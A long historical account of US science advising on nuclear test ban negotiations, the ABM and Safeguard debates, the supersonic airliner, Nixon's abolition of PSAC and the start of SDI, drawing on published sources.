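The experts quickly agreed that tests in the air and the sea could be detected from their sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. Underground tests give off only seismic waves, and the experts knew one way to tell these tests from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should move the ground upwards at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and at some stations the first movement is downwards. The method therefore required enough stations to surround an event, each sensitive enough to pick out the first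 movement from the background noise.

The experts had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT; the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.) *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the bargaining that followed. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton and above would take about 650 stations. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He thought this would identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more.

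Both sides accepted Penney's plan. It would leave between 20 and 100 events a year that might be five-kiloton explosions, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. The experts did not settle who would decide when to inspect. The Western scientists wanted an inspection after every suspicious event, while the Soviet scientists wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

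The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty and to stop testing for a year once talks began on 31 October. With extensions, the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

### New data and the big hole

In October 1958, just before the pause, the United States carried out several more underground tests in Nevada, the Hardtack II series. Their seismic signals were weaker than the experts had expected from the Rainier test. Small explosions would therefore be harder to identify, and many more earthquakes would resemble a bomb of any given size. In January 1959 American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that the Geneva network could identify events down to about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, told Congress that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year looked like five-kiloton bombs, including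 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

Romney's estimate was badly wrong. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s the true figure for the two countries had turned out to be about zero. Among other errors, Romney had assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more worldwide, where the modern figure is about 7,500. But Eisenhower had no better estimate in 1959, and his own science advisers had helped bring him the bad news.

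Albert Latter, a physicist at the Rand Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the air force, then gave opponents of a ban a stronger argument. At Teller's suggestion, he and his colleagues had worked out how to muffle a nuclear explosion. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it, which sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is too low to deform them permanently, so the rock springs back and much less energy travels away. Latter calculated that this effect, called decoupling, could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300.

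The American delegation's formula for relating a bomb's size to its seismic signal shows why this mattered. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which a signal ten times as strong scores one point more. According to Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the Americans put the magnitude *M* of an explosion of *Y* kilotons at

*M* = 3.65 + log₁₀ *Y*

A 300-kiloton bomb, 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, would have a magnitude of 3.65 + log₁₀ 300 (2.48), or about 6.1. Weakening its signal 300-fold subtracts the same 2.48, leaving 3.65, the magnitude of a one-kiloton bomb in solid rock. By this formula, the largest explosion a cheat could hide is the network's threshold yield multiplied by the decoupling factor.

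| Network's threshold | No cavity | Signal 10 times weaker | Signal 300 times weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kilotons (Geneva, 1958) | 5 kilotons | 50 kilotons | 1,500 kilotons |
| 20 kilotons (American revision, 1959) | 20 kilotons | 200 kilotons | 6,000 kilotons |

The tenfold reduction comes from a panel that Killian appointed under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner. The panel thought Latter's figure was too pessimistic, and it also looked for ways to repair the Geneva system. It suggested 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones, which it thought could identify 98% of one-kiloton events.

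Nobody had yet dug such a hole. Conventional explosives set off in cavities in 1960 supported the theory but reduced the seismic signal by a factor lower than 300. In 1962 American researchers planned a cavity for an explosion of just 100 tons, which they expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started digging it. A 300-kiloton test would have been 3,000 times as large, and the Soviet Union would have had to dig the hole in secret.

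### One set of data, two answers

Soviet and Western scientists met again in Geneva in November and December 1959 to discuss the new evidence. Bethe, who wanted a test ban, and Latter, who did not, both argued that the decoupling theory was sound. Bethe recalled that the Russians seemed stunned by the suggestion that they might cheat on such a scale. One Soviet scientist replied that a large cavity might even strengthen the signal.

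The American and Soviet scientists also disagreed about the Hardtack measurements. The Soviet seismologists left out readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves, and recalculated others. Their formula was *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ *Y*, where *M* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. It gave a one-kiloton bomb a magnitude of 4.2, about half a point higher than the American formula did. Because large earthquakes are much rarer than small ones, that half point greatly reduced the estimated number of earthquakes at least as strong as a one-kiloton bomb. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year, and the Soviet delegation's final figure was 3,000. The original conference had estimated 10,000.

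Barth found that the scientists split by nationality on every disputed point, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. He found no evidence in the records that either side argued in bad faith, and the data were thin enough for honest people to interpret them in ways that suited their governments.

### The bargain over inspections

The diplomats had to decide how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit suspicious sites. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. It also asked to inspect about 30% of the unidentified events, which it expected to require about 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union.

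A country that wanted to develop a new weapon would probably need several tests, so inspecting only 30% of events could still expose it. If inspectors chose sites at random, the country would have a 70% chance of getting away with one test, but only about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of getting away with five. Bethe's panel had noted in 1958 that the risk to a cheat would rise rapidly with the number of tests.

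The Soviet Union accepted the magnitude limit in March 1960, on condition that both sides also refrained from smaller tests for a time, but it would not accept a quota of inspections. On 1 May it shot down an American U-2, and relations between the two governments collapsed. When talks resumed in 1961, the United States still wanted 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three.

Wiesner repeatedly lost arguments about testing over the next year. In July 1961 a PSAC panel under the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky found no urgent military need for new tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff attacked the report, and Kennedy decided in August to resume testing, though the Soviet Union was the first to announce that it would resume. Wiesner then tried to keep American tests underground, telling Kennedy in December that atmospheric tests were "not critical or even very important". National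 Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy told Kennedy that he could refuse atmospheric tests if he cared enough, but should not rest the decision on "politically vulnerable disbelievers like Wiesner". Atmospheric testing resumed in April 1962.

Meanwhile, following the Berkner panel's advice, the government had increased its spending on seismology more than thirtyfold. By the summer of 1962 American researchers had cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and they expected only 10 to 15 of these to remain unidentified. The three inspections the Soviet Union offered would have covered 20 to 30% of the unidentified earthquakes, close to the share the United States had asked for in 1960. The offer was somewhat less generous than this comparison suggests, because the United States now wanted to ban smaller tests too, and there were many more small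 earthquakes to check.

The two sides came close to agreeing on a number of inspections but never did. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten, and Khrushchev offered two or three. Early in 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was prepared to accept six. By June Khrushchev was calling inspection a form of espionage and seemed ready to withdraw his offer.

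Better seismology could not close the gap, because neither side based its number of inspections on seismology alone. Wiesner thought that almost any inspections would deter cheating, while Glenn Seaborg, now chairman of the AEC, wanted the number of inspections to rise with the number of earthquakes. Bridger notes that they did not disagree about the seismic evidence. Some opponents of a ban had reasons unrelated to Soviet cheating. Seaborg told colleagues in July 1962 that his agency was chiefly worried about how ending underground testing would affect the vitality of its own laboratories. In June 1963 the Joint Chiefs made it clear that they might testify against a complete ban. If they had, the ban would have had little chance of winning the two-thirds majority it needed in the Senate.

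### The treaty of 1963

Each side could monitor a ban that left out underground tests without entering the other's territory, because explosions in the air or the sea send debris and waves far beyond a country's borders. Eisenhower proposed a ban of this kind in April 1959, but Khrushchev refused it. The United States and Britain offered another in August 1962, alongside a complete ban, and he refused both. On 2 July 1963 he said he would accept a partial ban.

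Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow with instructions to try for a complete ban and settle for a partial one. The American delegation included one seismologist, Frank Press, but the Soviet side said that all its seismologists were away or unavailable. The negotiators soon gave up on banning underground tests and agreed on a text within ten days. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August, prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as well as any others that spread radioactive debris beyond the territory of the country responsible. It made no provision for inspectors or control posts. An American panel had warned that tests in outer space or inland waters would be hard to detect, but both governments accepted that risk.

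In the Senate, Teller argued that the United States needed atmospheric tests to learn more about the effects of nuclear weapons. If senators approved the treaty, he told them, "You will have given away the future safety of this country." John Foster, the director of Livermore, also urged them to reject it. York, who had left Livermore by then, supported the treaty. He told a Senate committee that the arms race, in which security kept shrinking as military power grew, had "no technical solution". The physicist Freeman Dyson testified for the treaty on behalf of the Federation of American Scientists, and PSAC stated publicly that the United States could detect violations. Kennedy's staff encouraged eminent scientists such as Rabi and Kistiakowsky to meet senators privately, and tried to keep peace groups in the background.

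The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty only in return for four promises. The government would continue an extensive programme of underground tests, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric testing, and improve its ability to detect violations. Seaborg later called this "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

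### The Pugwash meetings

Soviet and Western scientists also met outside the official talks. In 1957 the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell founded the Pugwash Conferences, named after the village in Nova Scotia where the first was held. Participants spoke as individuals, though some also advised governments. Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, credits the meetings with laying the groundwork for the 1963 treaty.

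The best evidence of the Pugwash conferences' influence comes from the London conference in 1962, where three American and three Soviet scientists proposed placing sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", inside each country to record earthquakes and explosions. Within months the Soviet government had taken up the proposal in the official talks and named three possible sites. But it wanted the boxes to replace inspections, which the West would not accept, and the partial ban signed in 1963 did not require them. Pugwash therefore had a traceable effect on the failed negotiations for a complete ban, but its effect on the partial ban is harder to show. The conferences may have made each side's scientists more willing to trust the other's, but Soviet scientists had little power over their government. When an American colleague met some of them in England in September 1961, they were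 "depressed and defensive" about the new Soviet tests.

### What moved the two governments

Fear of fallout explains the form of the treaty better than PSAC's advice does. The treaty banned the tests that spread radioactivity but still allowed underground tests, which mainly worried arms controllers. Scientists helped create that fear of fallout, but mostly as experts outside government. Rotblat calculated that the American government was greatly understating the radioactivity its tests released. The chemist Linus Pauling started an appeal for a test ban in 1957, and 11,000 scientists around the world signed it within months.

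The Cuban missile crisis better explains the timing of the agreement, because it made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to compromise. The West had drafted a partial ban two months before the crisis, so the crisis cannot explain where that idea came from. Kennedy's own aims also mattered. He kept returning to the subject after his advisers had lost hope, and he wanted a Senate majority large enough to make the treaty a first step towards further agreements.

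The case that PSAC influenced policy is strongest for 1958. According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower had previously been interested in limiting tests but reluctant to oppose the AEC. The new committee, whose judgement he trusted, gave him technical arguments for a ban, and within months he had agreed to talks and a pause in testing. He might have done so anyway, because he was also under pressure from the Soviet halt in testing and protests about fallout. Even Teller proposed a limited pause that July, because he feared broader restrictions. Historians disagree about how much the scientists mattered. Bridger thinks their role in both Eisenhower's failure and Kennedy's partial success is easy to exaggerate, since the outcome also depended on Soviet policy and crises elsewhere. But without PSAC, Eisenhower would probably have continued to hear from Strauss and Teller that a ban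 was technically hopeless, so the committee's advice seems to have made a real difference in starting negotiations.

In 1963 the scientists' support probably made less difference than the Joint Chiefs' agreement not to oppose the treaty. Wiesner had kept arguing for a complete ban within the government, but he could not secure one. Eisenhower had also wanted a complete ban. Garwin recalls that Eisenhower, in his farewell to the American people, called the lack of one the greatest failure of his or any administration. Governments did not sign a complete ban until 1996.

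## Missile defence, the supersonic airliner and the end of the President's committee, 1967–1973

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) spent much of the 1960s arguing, for some years successfully, against an antiballistic missile (ABM) system, a network of interceptors meant to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. According to *Advising or Legitimizing*, another part of Primack and von Hippel's 1974 book, Eisenhower declined to deploy such a system after consulting the committee. Kennedy attacked him for this in the 1960 campaign, but once in office he listened to his own science advisers and also declined. Under Johnson and Nixon, the advisers lost the argument inside the government. Several then took their case to Congress and the public, first on missile defence and then on a supersonic airliner. Nixon abolished the committee in January 1973.

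### The meeting of January 1967

Late in 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara disclosed that the Soviet Union was deploying an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an American one, and the Senate had already added $167.9 million for it that the administration had not requested. McNamara thought it a waste, and to persuade Johnson he brought to the White House all the past and present presidential science advisers and directors of defence research (the Pentagon's senior technical officials).

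The question was whether a nationwide defence against a Soviet missile attack would work, and whether the United States should build one. Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, reports that the experts answered no without dissent, though a minority favoured a thin defence against China, which had tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964. Primack and von Hippel name only one supporter of a thin system, John Foster, who was then director of defence research and had opposed the test ban treaty as head of the Livermore weapons laboratory.

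Johnson was not impressed. In August and September the chairmen of two powerful congressional committees demanded deployment, and in mid-September Nixon, preparing to run for president, promised to make missile defence a campaign issue. Four days later, McNamara announced a light system against China, later called Sentinel. Most of his speech argued against a heavy system aimed at the Soviet Union. He cited the seven scientists who had unanimously opposed a heavy system, but did not mention that all of them except Foster had opposed the light one too. Primack and von Hippel concluded that Sentinel was really "a Republican-oriented system".

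The scientists may have helped to keep the system light, but Johnson also had a financial reason to avoid a heavy one. The $20 billion price of an earlier proposal had already deterred him in 1965, when he had the Vietnam War to pay for.

### How an attacker could get through

Sentinel would have used two kinds of interceptor, both with nuclear warheads. Spartan was to destroy enemy warheads high above the atmosphere to protect a wide area, and the faster, short-range Sprint was to catch those that got past. Large radars would find the targets and guide the interceptors. In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, the physicist who had pressed for the pesticide study, explained in *Scientific American* how even a fairly unsophisticated enemy could defeat Sentinel.

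The simplest method was to add decoys. In space there is no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a warhead and can look the same on radar. The defender can wait until the atmosphere slows the balloons more than the warheads, but by then only a short-range interceptor can reach a warhead in time, and the defender would need batteries of these interceptors near every place it wanted to protect.

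An attacker could also blind the radars. A nuclear explosion at high altitude strips electrons from atoms over a large region, and the free electrons absorb and bend radar waves. The attacker could set off one warhead early and send the others behind it. The defender's own nuclear interceptors would cause some of the same interference.

The radars were good targets. They were so expensive that the army could afford only a few, and they could withstand much less blast than a missile silo. An attacker who destroyed one radar would disable all the interceptors that depended on it.

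Finally, the attacker could send more warheads than there were interceptors. The Pentagon agreed that this worked, since it was developing multiple warheads for American missiles to overwhelm any Soviet defence. PSAC's members pointed out that the Soviet Union could do the same.

Supporters of Sentinel replied that China's first missiles would be few and crude. Marvin Goldberger, a physicist who had chaired PSAC's panel on strategic weapons, thought this underrated the Chinese. He argued that they would design their missiles after seeing the finished American defence, and that if they only wanted to kill Americans they could attack Hawaii or use ships.

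### Safeguard and the tied vote

Congress approved Sentinel with little debate. Opposition grew when the army began acquiring land for nuclear-armed interceptors near Boston, Chicago and other cities, and scientists who had left government joined residents in opposing the system. Army Secretary Stanley Resor planned to contact outside scientists who might write articles in favour of Sentinel and to give them "all possible assistance", according to a *Washington Post* editorial reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971).

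Nixon took office in January 1969 and ordered a review. On 14 March he announced Safeguard, which used essentially the same interceptors and radars but moved them away from the cities. Its main purpose was now to protect Minuteman, the force of 1,000 American missiles in underground silos. The change was politically shrewd, since few people could call it provocative to defend weapons meant to deter an attack. But engineers had designed the components for a different task.

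The Senate Armed Services Committee had heard no opponents of missile defence at its 1968 hearings. A Foreign Relations subcommittee under Albert Gore now heard many, including Bethe, Killian, Kistiakowsky and York. They argued that the defence would be easy to penetrate and could start a new arms race. Over the following months the debate moved towards the first argument, because opponents hoped technical objections would win over senators of all political views.

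In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on the critical amendment, Vice President Spiro Agnew voted with the administration, and the Safeguard missile defence system went ahead. *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, a 1982 retrospective, calls the debate the first time that the technological arguments about such a weapon "were fully explored before the public".

### How many Minutemen would survive

The best-known technical quarrel of 1969 was over how many Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet surprise attack in the mid-1970s if they were undefended. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon weapons analyst, estimated that a quarter would survive. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago who supported Safeguard, estimated 5%.

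Both were considering an attack by the SS-9, a large Soviet missile. The administration projected that the Soviet Union might have 420 of them by the mid-1970s, each carrying three five-megaton warheads that could strike separate targets. That made 1,260 warheads for 1,000 silos, too few to attack every silo twice. What happened when a missile failed therefore mattered a great deal.

Wohlstetter assumed that Soviet commanders would notice most missile failures and quickly retarget spare missiles at the silos that had been missed, a tactic called reprogramming. He also gave each working warhead a 95% chance of destroying its silo. Rathjens knew of no evidence that either country used reprogramming, made other assumptions more favourable to Minuteman's survival, and made some small errors.

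A simplified calculation shows how much such choices can change the result. Suppose one missile in five fails. With perfect reprogramming, the 1,008 working warheads are just enough to cover all 1,000 silos once, and 5% of the silos, or about 50, survive. Without reprogramming, 740 silos have one warhead aimed at them and 260 have two, and each warhead has a 76% chance (0.8 × 0.95) of destroying its target. The expected number of surviving silos is then 740 × 0.24 + 260 × 0.24², or about 190. If the silos are also slightly tougher, and a working warhead has an 87% chance of destroying one, the number rises to about 250.

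| Chance that a working warhead destroys its silo | Reprogramming | Silos surviving out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Perfect | 50 |
| 95% | None | 190 |
| 87% | None | 250 |

Small differences in assumptions can therefore produce both men's answers. Doty, himself an experienced arms control adviser, wrote that the calculation needed only high-school mathematics and that nobody should have given either figure much weight.

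The two sides also disagreed about whether the Soviet Union could destroy American missiles and bombers in one attack. Missiles from nearby submarines could reach the bomber bases well before SS-9 missiles from the Soviet Union could reach the Minuteman silos. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, the explosions at the bases would warn the Minuteman crews in time to fire. If it timed them to arrive together, the bombers could take off while the SS-9s were still in flight. Safeguard's supporters suggested that submarines might prevent the Minuteman missiles from launching by exploding a barrage of warheads above the silos until the SS-9s arrived, but opponents thought no sane planner would rely on this tactic.

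Opponents conceded that Minuteman would eventually become vulnerable if the Soviet Union kept building missiles, but their main argument was that Safeguard would do little to protect it. Enough Minutemen would survive an attack by a small SS-9 force without a defence, while a large force would exhaust Safeguard's interceptors or destroy its radars. Garwin thought the range in between might be as narrow as 10% of the Soviet force, so Moscow would have trouble building a force that Safeguard could usefully resist, even if Moscow wanted to. Supporters mostly talked about the danger to Minuteman and said little about whether Safeguard would reduce it.

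Minuteman proved less vulnerable than either estimate had predicted. The Soviet Union stopped at about 300 SS-9s and did not test independently targeted warheads until 1973. Its later missiles did threaten the silos, but Safeguard had closed by then.

### The Operations Research Society's verdict

In November 1969, three months after the vote, Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA), to which he belonged, to examine his opponents' professional conduct. Operations research is the mathematical study of how to run complex systems. The society appointed a committee of six, whose report appeared in September 1971.

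The committee found the opponents' analyses "often inappropriate, misleading", according to an article by the columnist Joseph Alsop, reprinted in the Congressional Record's *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation* (1971). It accused Rathjens of leaving out data that would have weakened his case, and criticised two of his allies, Jerome Wiesner and the physicist Steven Weinberg, for misusing sources. Alsop noted that some of the committee's members had opposed the ABM, and that the scientists it criticised had refused to take part.

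Rathjens answered that the report was technically incompetent. He said the two estimates differed because people had made different judgements about what Soviet weapons would be like in six years, and that he would now raise his own estimate. He also objected that the society had concentrated on Minuteman's vulnerability, when the Senate had been voting on whether Safeguard would reduce it.

Garwin agreed with him in a long letter printed in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972). He counted 63 pages of criticism of individuals and fewer than two on the administration's failure to address how easily an enemy could defeat the system. The committee had also told opponents of the pin-down theory to prove that no such tactic could succeed, which Garwin thought put the burden of proof on the wrong side. He wrote that a climber who needs 300 feet of rope and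 has bought 200 is entitled to feel cheated, even if the shop could have sold him more.

The society's vice president, Leslie Edie, defended the investigation in the same collection. He pointed out that astronomers had publicly criticised Immanuel Velikovsky's theories of the solar system, although Velikovsky never claimed to be an astronomer. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the accused were not members, but it does not address the complaint that the society had held something like a trial without rules, at the request of one of the parties. Five members of the society's council had opposed publication for much the same reason.

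Howard Margolis, an analyst who had written a long study of the debate, thought Rathjens had at first overstated how safe Minuteman was but had publicly retreated from that claim two months before the Senate voted. The White House was delighted with the report. Donald Rumsfeld, then a counsellor to Nixon, wrote to thank the society's president and predicted that experts would be "considerably more careful" before Congress in future.

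### The advice the Pentagon cited

When Senator J. William Fulbright asked in March 1969 which independent scientists supported Safeguard, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird promised him a list, which had eight names. Gore invited four of them, and one declined, saying his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified". The other three supported Nixon's decision but did not try to rebut the technical objections. One of the three, Gordon MacDonald, a PSAC member, endorsed only a very limited deployment. The administration let him testify but asked the rest of the committee, who almost unanimously thought Safeguard senseless, to keep their views confidential.

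Laird's deputy, David Packard, told the senators that he had consulted Wolfgang Panofsky, the Stanford physicist who had led PSAC's 1961 study of nuclear testing. Panofsky appeared two days later and explained that he and Packard had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour. Panofsky considered the deployment unwise. Foster's office listed PSAC among the bodies it had consulted, but it did not go to the committee until three days after Nixon announced his decision.

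The clearest misrepresentation came in June 1970, when the administration wanted money for more sites. Foster told Gore's subcommittee that he had assembled a panel of scientists, more of them against Safeguard than for it, and had asked them to put politics aside and judge whether the equipment would do its job. He said they had reported that it would.

Lawrence O'Neill, whose research institute was an ABM contractor, chaired the panel. But its members included two physicists from PSAC's strategic panel, Goldberger and Sidney Drell, and both wrote to Gore to deny what Foster had said. Drell wrote that Foster's remarks "indicate that we made recommendations that in fact we did not make". When a senator asked Drell whether he was showing contempt for Soviet capabilities, he replied that his contempt was for Safeguard's capabilities.

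The Pentagon at first called the O'Neill report confidential but released it in July. The panel had concluded that the government could devise a more cost-effective defence of Minuteman than the proposed expansion of Safeguard, and had reached no consensus on defence against China. Primack and von Hippel concluded that the administration valued its advisers' prestige more than their advice.

Scientists could expose these claims only because Congress was holding hearings and they were willing to speak. They had a modest success in 1970, when Senator John Stennis, a leading supporter of Safeguard, accepted their case against the area defence and took the lead in cutting it from the programme.

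### The supersonic airliner

In the same years the government was paying most of the cost of developing a supersonic transport (SST), a Boeing airliner meant to compete with the British and French Concorde. Early in 1969 a panel under Garwin reviewed the SST at Nixon's request and recommended that the government end the development contracts and withdraw its support. In September Nixon decided to continue the project.

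The White House refused to release Garwin's report. After Representative Henry Reuss asked about it, Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wrote to him in April 1970 that it would be "unfortunate to leave the impression" that the report was highly critical. Primack and von Hippel thought this wording was meant to deceive Reuss.

Garwin, then a member of PSAC, testified against the airliner in Congress that year. He relied on public information and kept the report confidential. His most memorable claim was that an SST taking off would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together.

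Sonic booms were another objection. In tests with military jets over American cities, the government had paid about $600 in damages for every million "man-booms" (one man-boom is one person hearing one boom). Primack and von Hippel imagined 400 airliners each flying 10,000 supersonic miles a day over land, with a boom path 50 miles wide and 60 people per square mile beneath it. That would produce 12 billion man-booms a day, or more than 4 trillion a year. They rounded this up to 5 trillion and estimated the damage at about $3 billion a year. A lower damage rate from the National Bureau of Standards would give about $1 billion. The government could have avoided most of this damage by keeping supersonic flights over the sea, but airlines would then have had fewer routes for the plane.

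The National Academy of Sciences gave little help to critics of the supersonic airliner. According to *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, its 1968 report on sonic boom damage was so misleading that the Academy set up a committee in 1971 to review controversial reports before publication.

Two environmentalists, Gary Soucie of Friends of the Earth and Lloyd Tupling of the Sierra Club, sued for Garwin's report under the Freedom of Information Act. The American Civil Liberties Union represented them. The courts had to decide whether the science adviser's office was a government agency, which had to disclose its records, or part of the president's personal staff. In April 1971 an appeals court ruled that it was an agency, and in August the White House released the report.

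By then Congress had stopped funding the airliner. The House voted against it in March 1971, and the Senate followed by 51 votes to 46. The report came too late to affect the vote, but Garwin's testimony came in time. Local groups who feared the noise also opposed the plane, as did conservationists, and economists as far apart politically as Paul Samuelson and Milton Friedman opposed the subsidy. The Senate vote was so close that any one of these may have been decisive. Garwin probably made it harder for the administration to dismiss the critics as amateurs.

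### The end of the committee

PSAC met for the last time in the autumn of 1972 to discuss how to improve its relations with the president. In his memoir *In War and Peace*, Stever (2002) recalls arriving late as Luis Alvarez, who had lobbied for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, was leaving. "We've been fired," Alvarez told him. On 26 January 1973 Nixon announced that he was abolishing the science adviser's office as well. Congress did not object within the 60 days it had to do so.

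The president could argue that if advisers he had trusted with unfinished plans then campaigned against him, he had reason to tell the next ones less. George Kistiakowsky, who was no supporter of Nixon, largely conceded this. In his 1974 article *Presidential Science Advising*, he found it "difficult to see" how an adviser could work confidentially for a president while publicly opposing policies the president had already chosen. He also reported that Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman had said he needed only facts, not policy advice.

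The committee's defenders valued it because its members were free to disagree. In 1974 James Killian told Congress that the president needed advice on weapons from people whose judgement did not depend on "the vested interests of the services". If advisers had to defend whatever the president decided, officials could use their names to promote it, as the Pentagon had done with the O'Neill panel. The administration had also applied its rule selectively, letting MacDonald speak in favour of Safeguard while asking his colleagues to stay silent.

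The facts do not support much of the charge that advisers broke confidence. Most of the scientists who testified against Safeguard were former advisers, and Kistiakowsky counted only "one or two" members who had publicly opposed Nixon's decisions on matters PSAC had discussed. Garwin made his opinion of the airliner public, but his report was released only through a court. The stronger complaint against him was that he had been disloyal. Nixon was entitled to replace an adviser for disloyalty, but he could have done so without abolishing the whole committee.

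PSAC's end had other causes besides public opposition, and Stever calls it simplistic to blame the ABM dispute alone. Under Kennedy, the Pentagon and the National Security Council had hired their own analysts and taken over much of PSAC's work on defence. Johnson had stopped seeing his advisers after he realised that they disliked the Vietnam War. Henry Kissinger insisted that all technical advice on national security reach Nixon through him. Kistiakowsky thought PSAC had also weakened itself by recruiting from so many fields that most members had little to contribute on any given subject.

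### The treaty and the airliner against the lost channel

In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors at each. They cut the limit to one site in 1974. The only Safeguard site, in North Dakota, became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House voted the next day to close it. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew.

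The advisers had lost the vote of 1969, but the treaty largely adopted their position that neither country would gain from a nationwide defence. It is less certain how far they caused it. The administration had presented Safeguard as a bargaining chip, and Soviet leaders might have been less willing to sign if the Senate had stopped it. But Doty dates the change in Soviet opinion to late 1967 and early 1968, before Safeguard existed, and credits several years of private discussions. He took part in such discussions, so he has a stake in this account, and the change also came just after the United States announced Sentinel. The scientists probably deserve more credit for the idea of limiting defences than for the timing of the agreement.

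Cancelling the airliner still looks like a sound decision. Concorde entered service in 1976 and flew until 2003, but never recovered its development costs.

By 1973 PSAC's access to the president was much less useful than it had been under Eisenhower, so the scientists who spoke out lost less than the committee's reputation suggests. Later presidents lost more, because they had no such body to consult. Kistiakowsky blamed its absence for several expensive mistakes, including the Space Shuttle, but Nixon had approved the shuttle a year before he abolished the committee.

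### What came afterwards

Nixon gave the science adviser's duties to Guyford Stever, who was already the full-time director of the National Science Foundation. Stever at first reported through the treasury secretary and had no role in defence. Bridger writes that later government advisers came increasingly from military and industrial work, and that officials often expected them to approve decisions already made. In August 1974, soon after Nixon resigned, the White House official Clay Whitehead admitted in a memorandum that relations with scientists had become "a bit strained" (Whitehead, 1974). Congress re-established a White House science office by law in 1976, and later presidents again appointed advisory councils.

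Congress had meanwhile acquired its own advisers. The Office of Technology Assessment opened late in 1973 under a board of six senators and six representatives, with a small staff that supervised studies by universities and research institutes. Because both parties shared control of it, a president could not suppress its reports, but Congress could still cut off its funding. After Republicans won both houses in 1994, the new majority ended its budget of about $22 million a year to save money. The office closed in September 1995, having produced some 750 studies.

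The largest recent dismissals have been in the executive branch. NPR's *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* (2026) reports, citing a count by the journal *Nature*, that the second Trump administration has ended more than 100 science-focused federal committees. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counts 150 ended at science agencies in 2025 alone. Hundreds of experts have lost their positions. The White House called the committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective" but did not answer questions about why it had ended particular ones.

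Nixon abolished a committee whose members had publicly opposed him. The recent cuts also included committees with no such history, such as groups on fisheries, space science and hospital infections. A committee on long COVID was cut before it had held a meeting. Hilary Babcock, who served on the infections committee, told NPR that government staff know the research literature but don't work in hospitals, so they may not see what it takes to carry out a recommendation.

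## Space-based missile defence in 1983 and the zero-yield test ban in 1995

In 1983, ten years after Nixon abolished his science committee, President Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would seek a way to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Most of the government's technical experts learned of the plan when the public did, and the thorough reviews came afterwards. In 1995 President Bill Clinton had to decide how complete a nuclear test ban to seek. He decided days after the Energy Department released a detailed study of the question by JASON, the group that had studied the bombing of North Vietnam.

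### The speech of March 1983

Reagan's interest in missile defence went back to 1967, when, as governor of California, he visited Edward Teller at the Livermore weapons laboratory, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)* (2018). In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, he called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars.

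White House insiders told the Los Angeles Times for *Scientists Scramble* (1985) that Reagan had avoided the normal channels because he expected the government's experts to reject missile defence. He wrote the passage of the speech himself and consulted only his security aide, Robert McFarlane, and his science adviser, George Keyworth. He had discussed the idea with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on 11 February, but Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* reports that the White House secretly turned that discussion into policy and did not tell the secretaries of state and defence until mid-March. McFarlane wanted to go slowly, but Reagan's political advisers wanted a big new idea for the speech.

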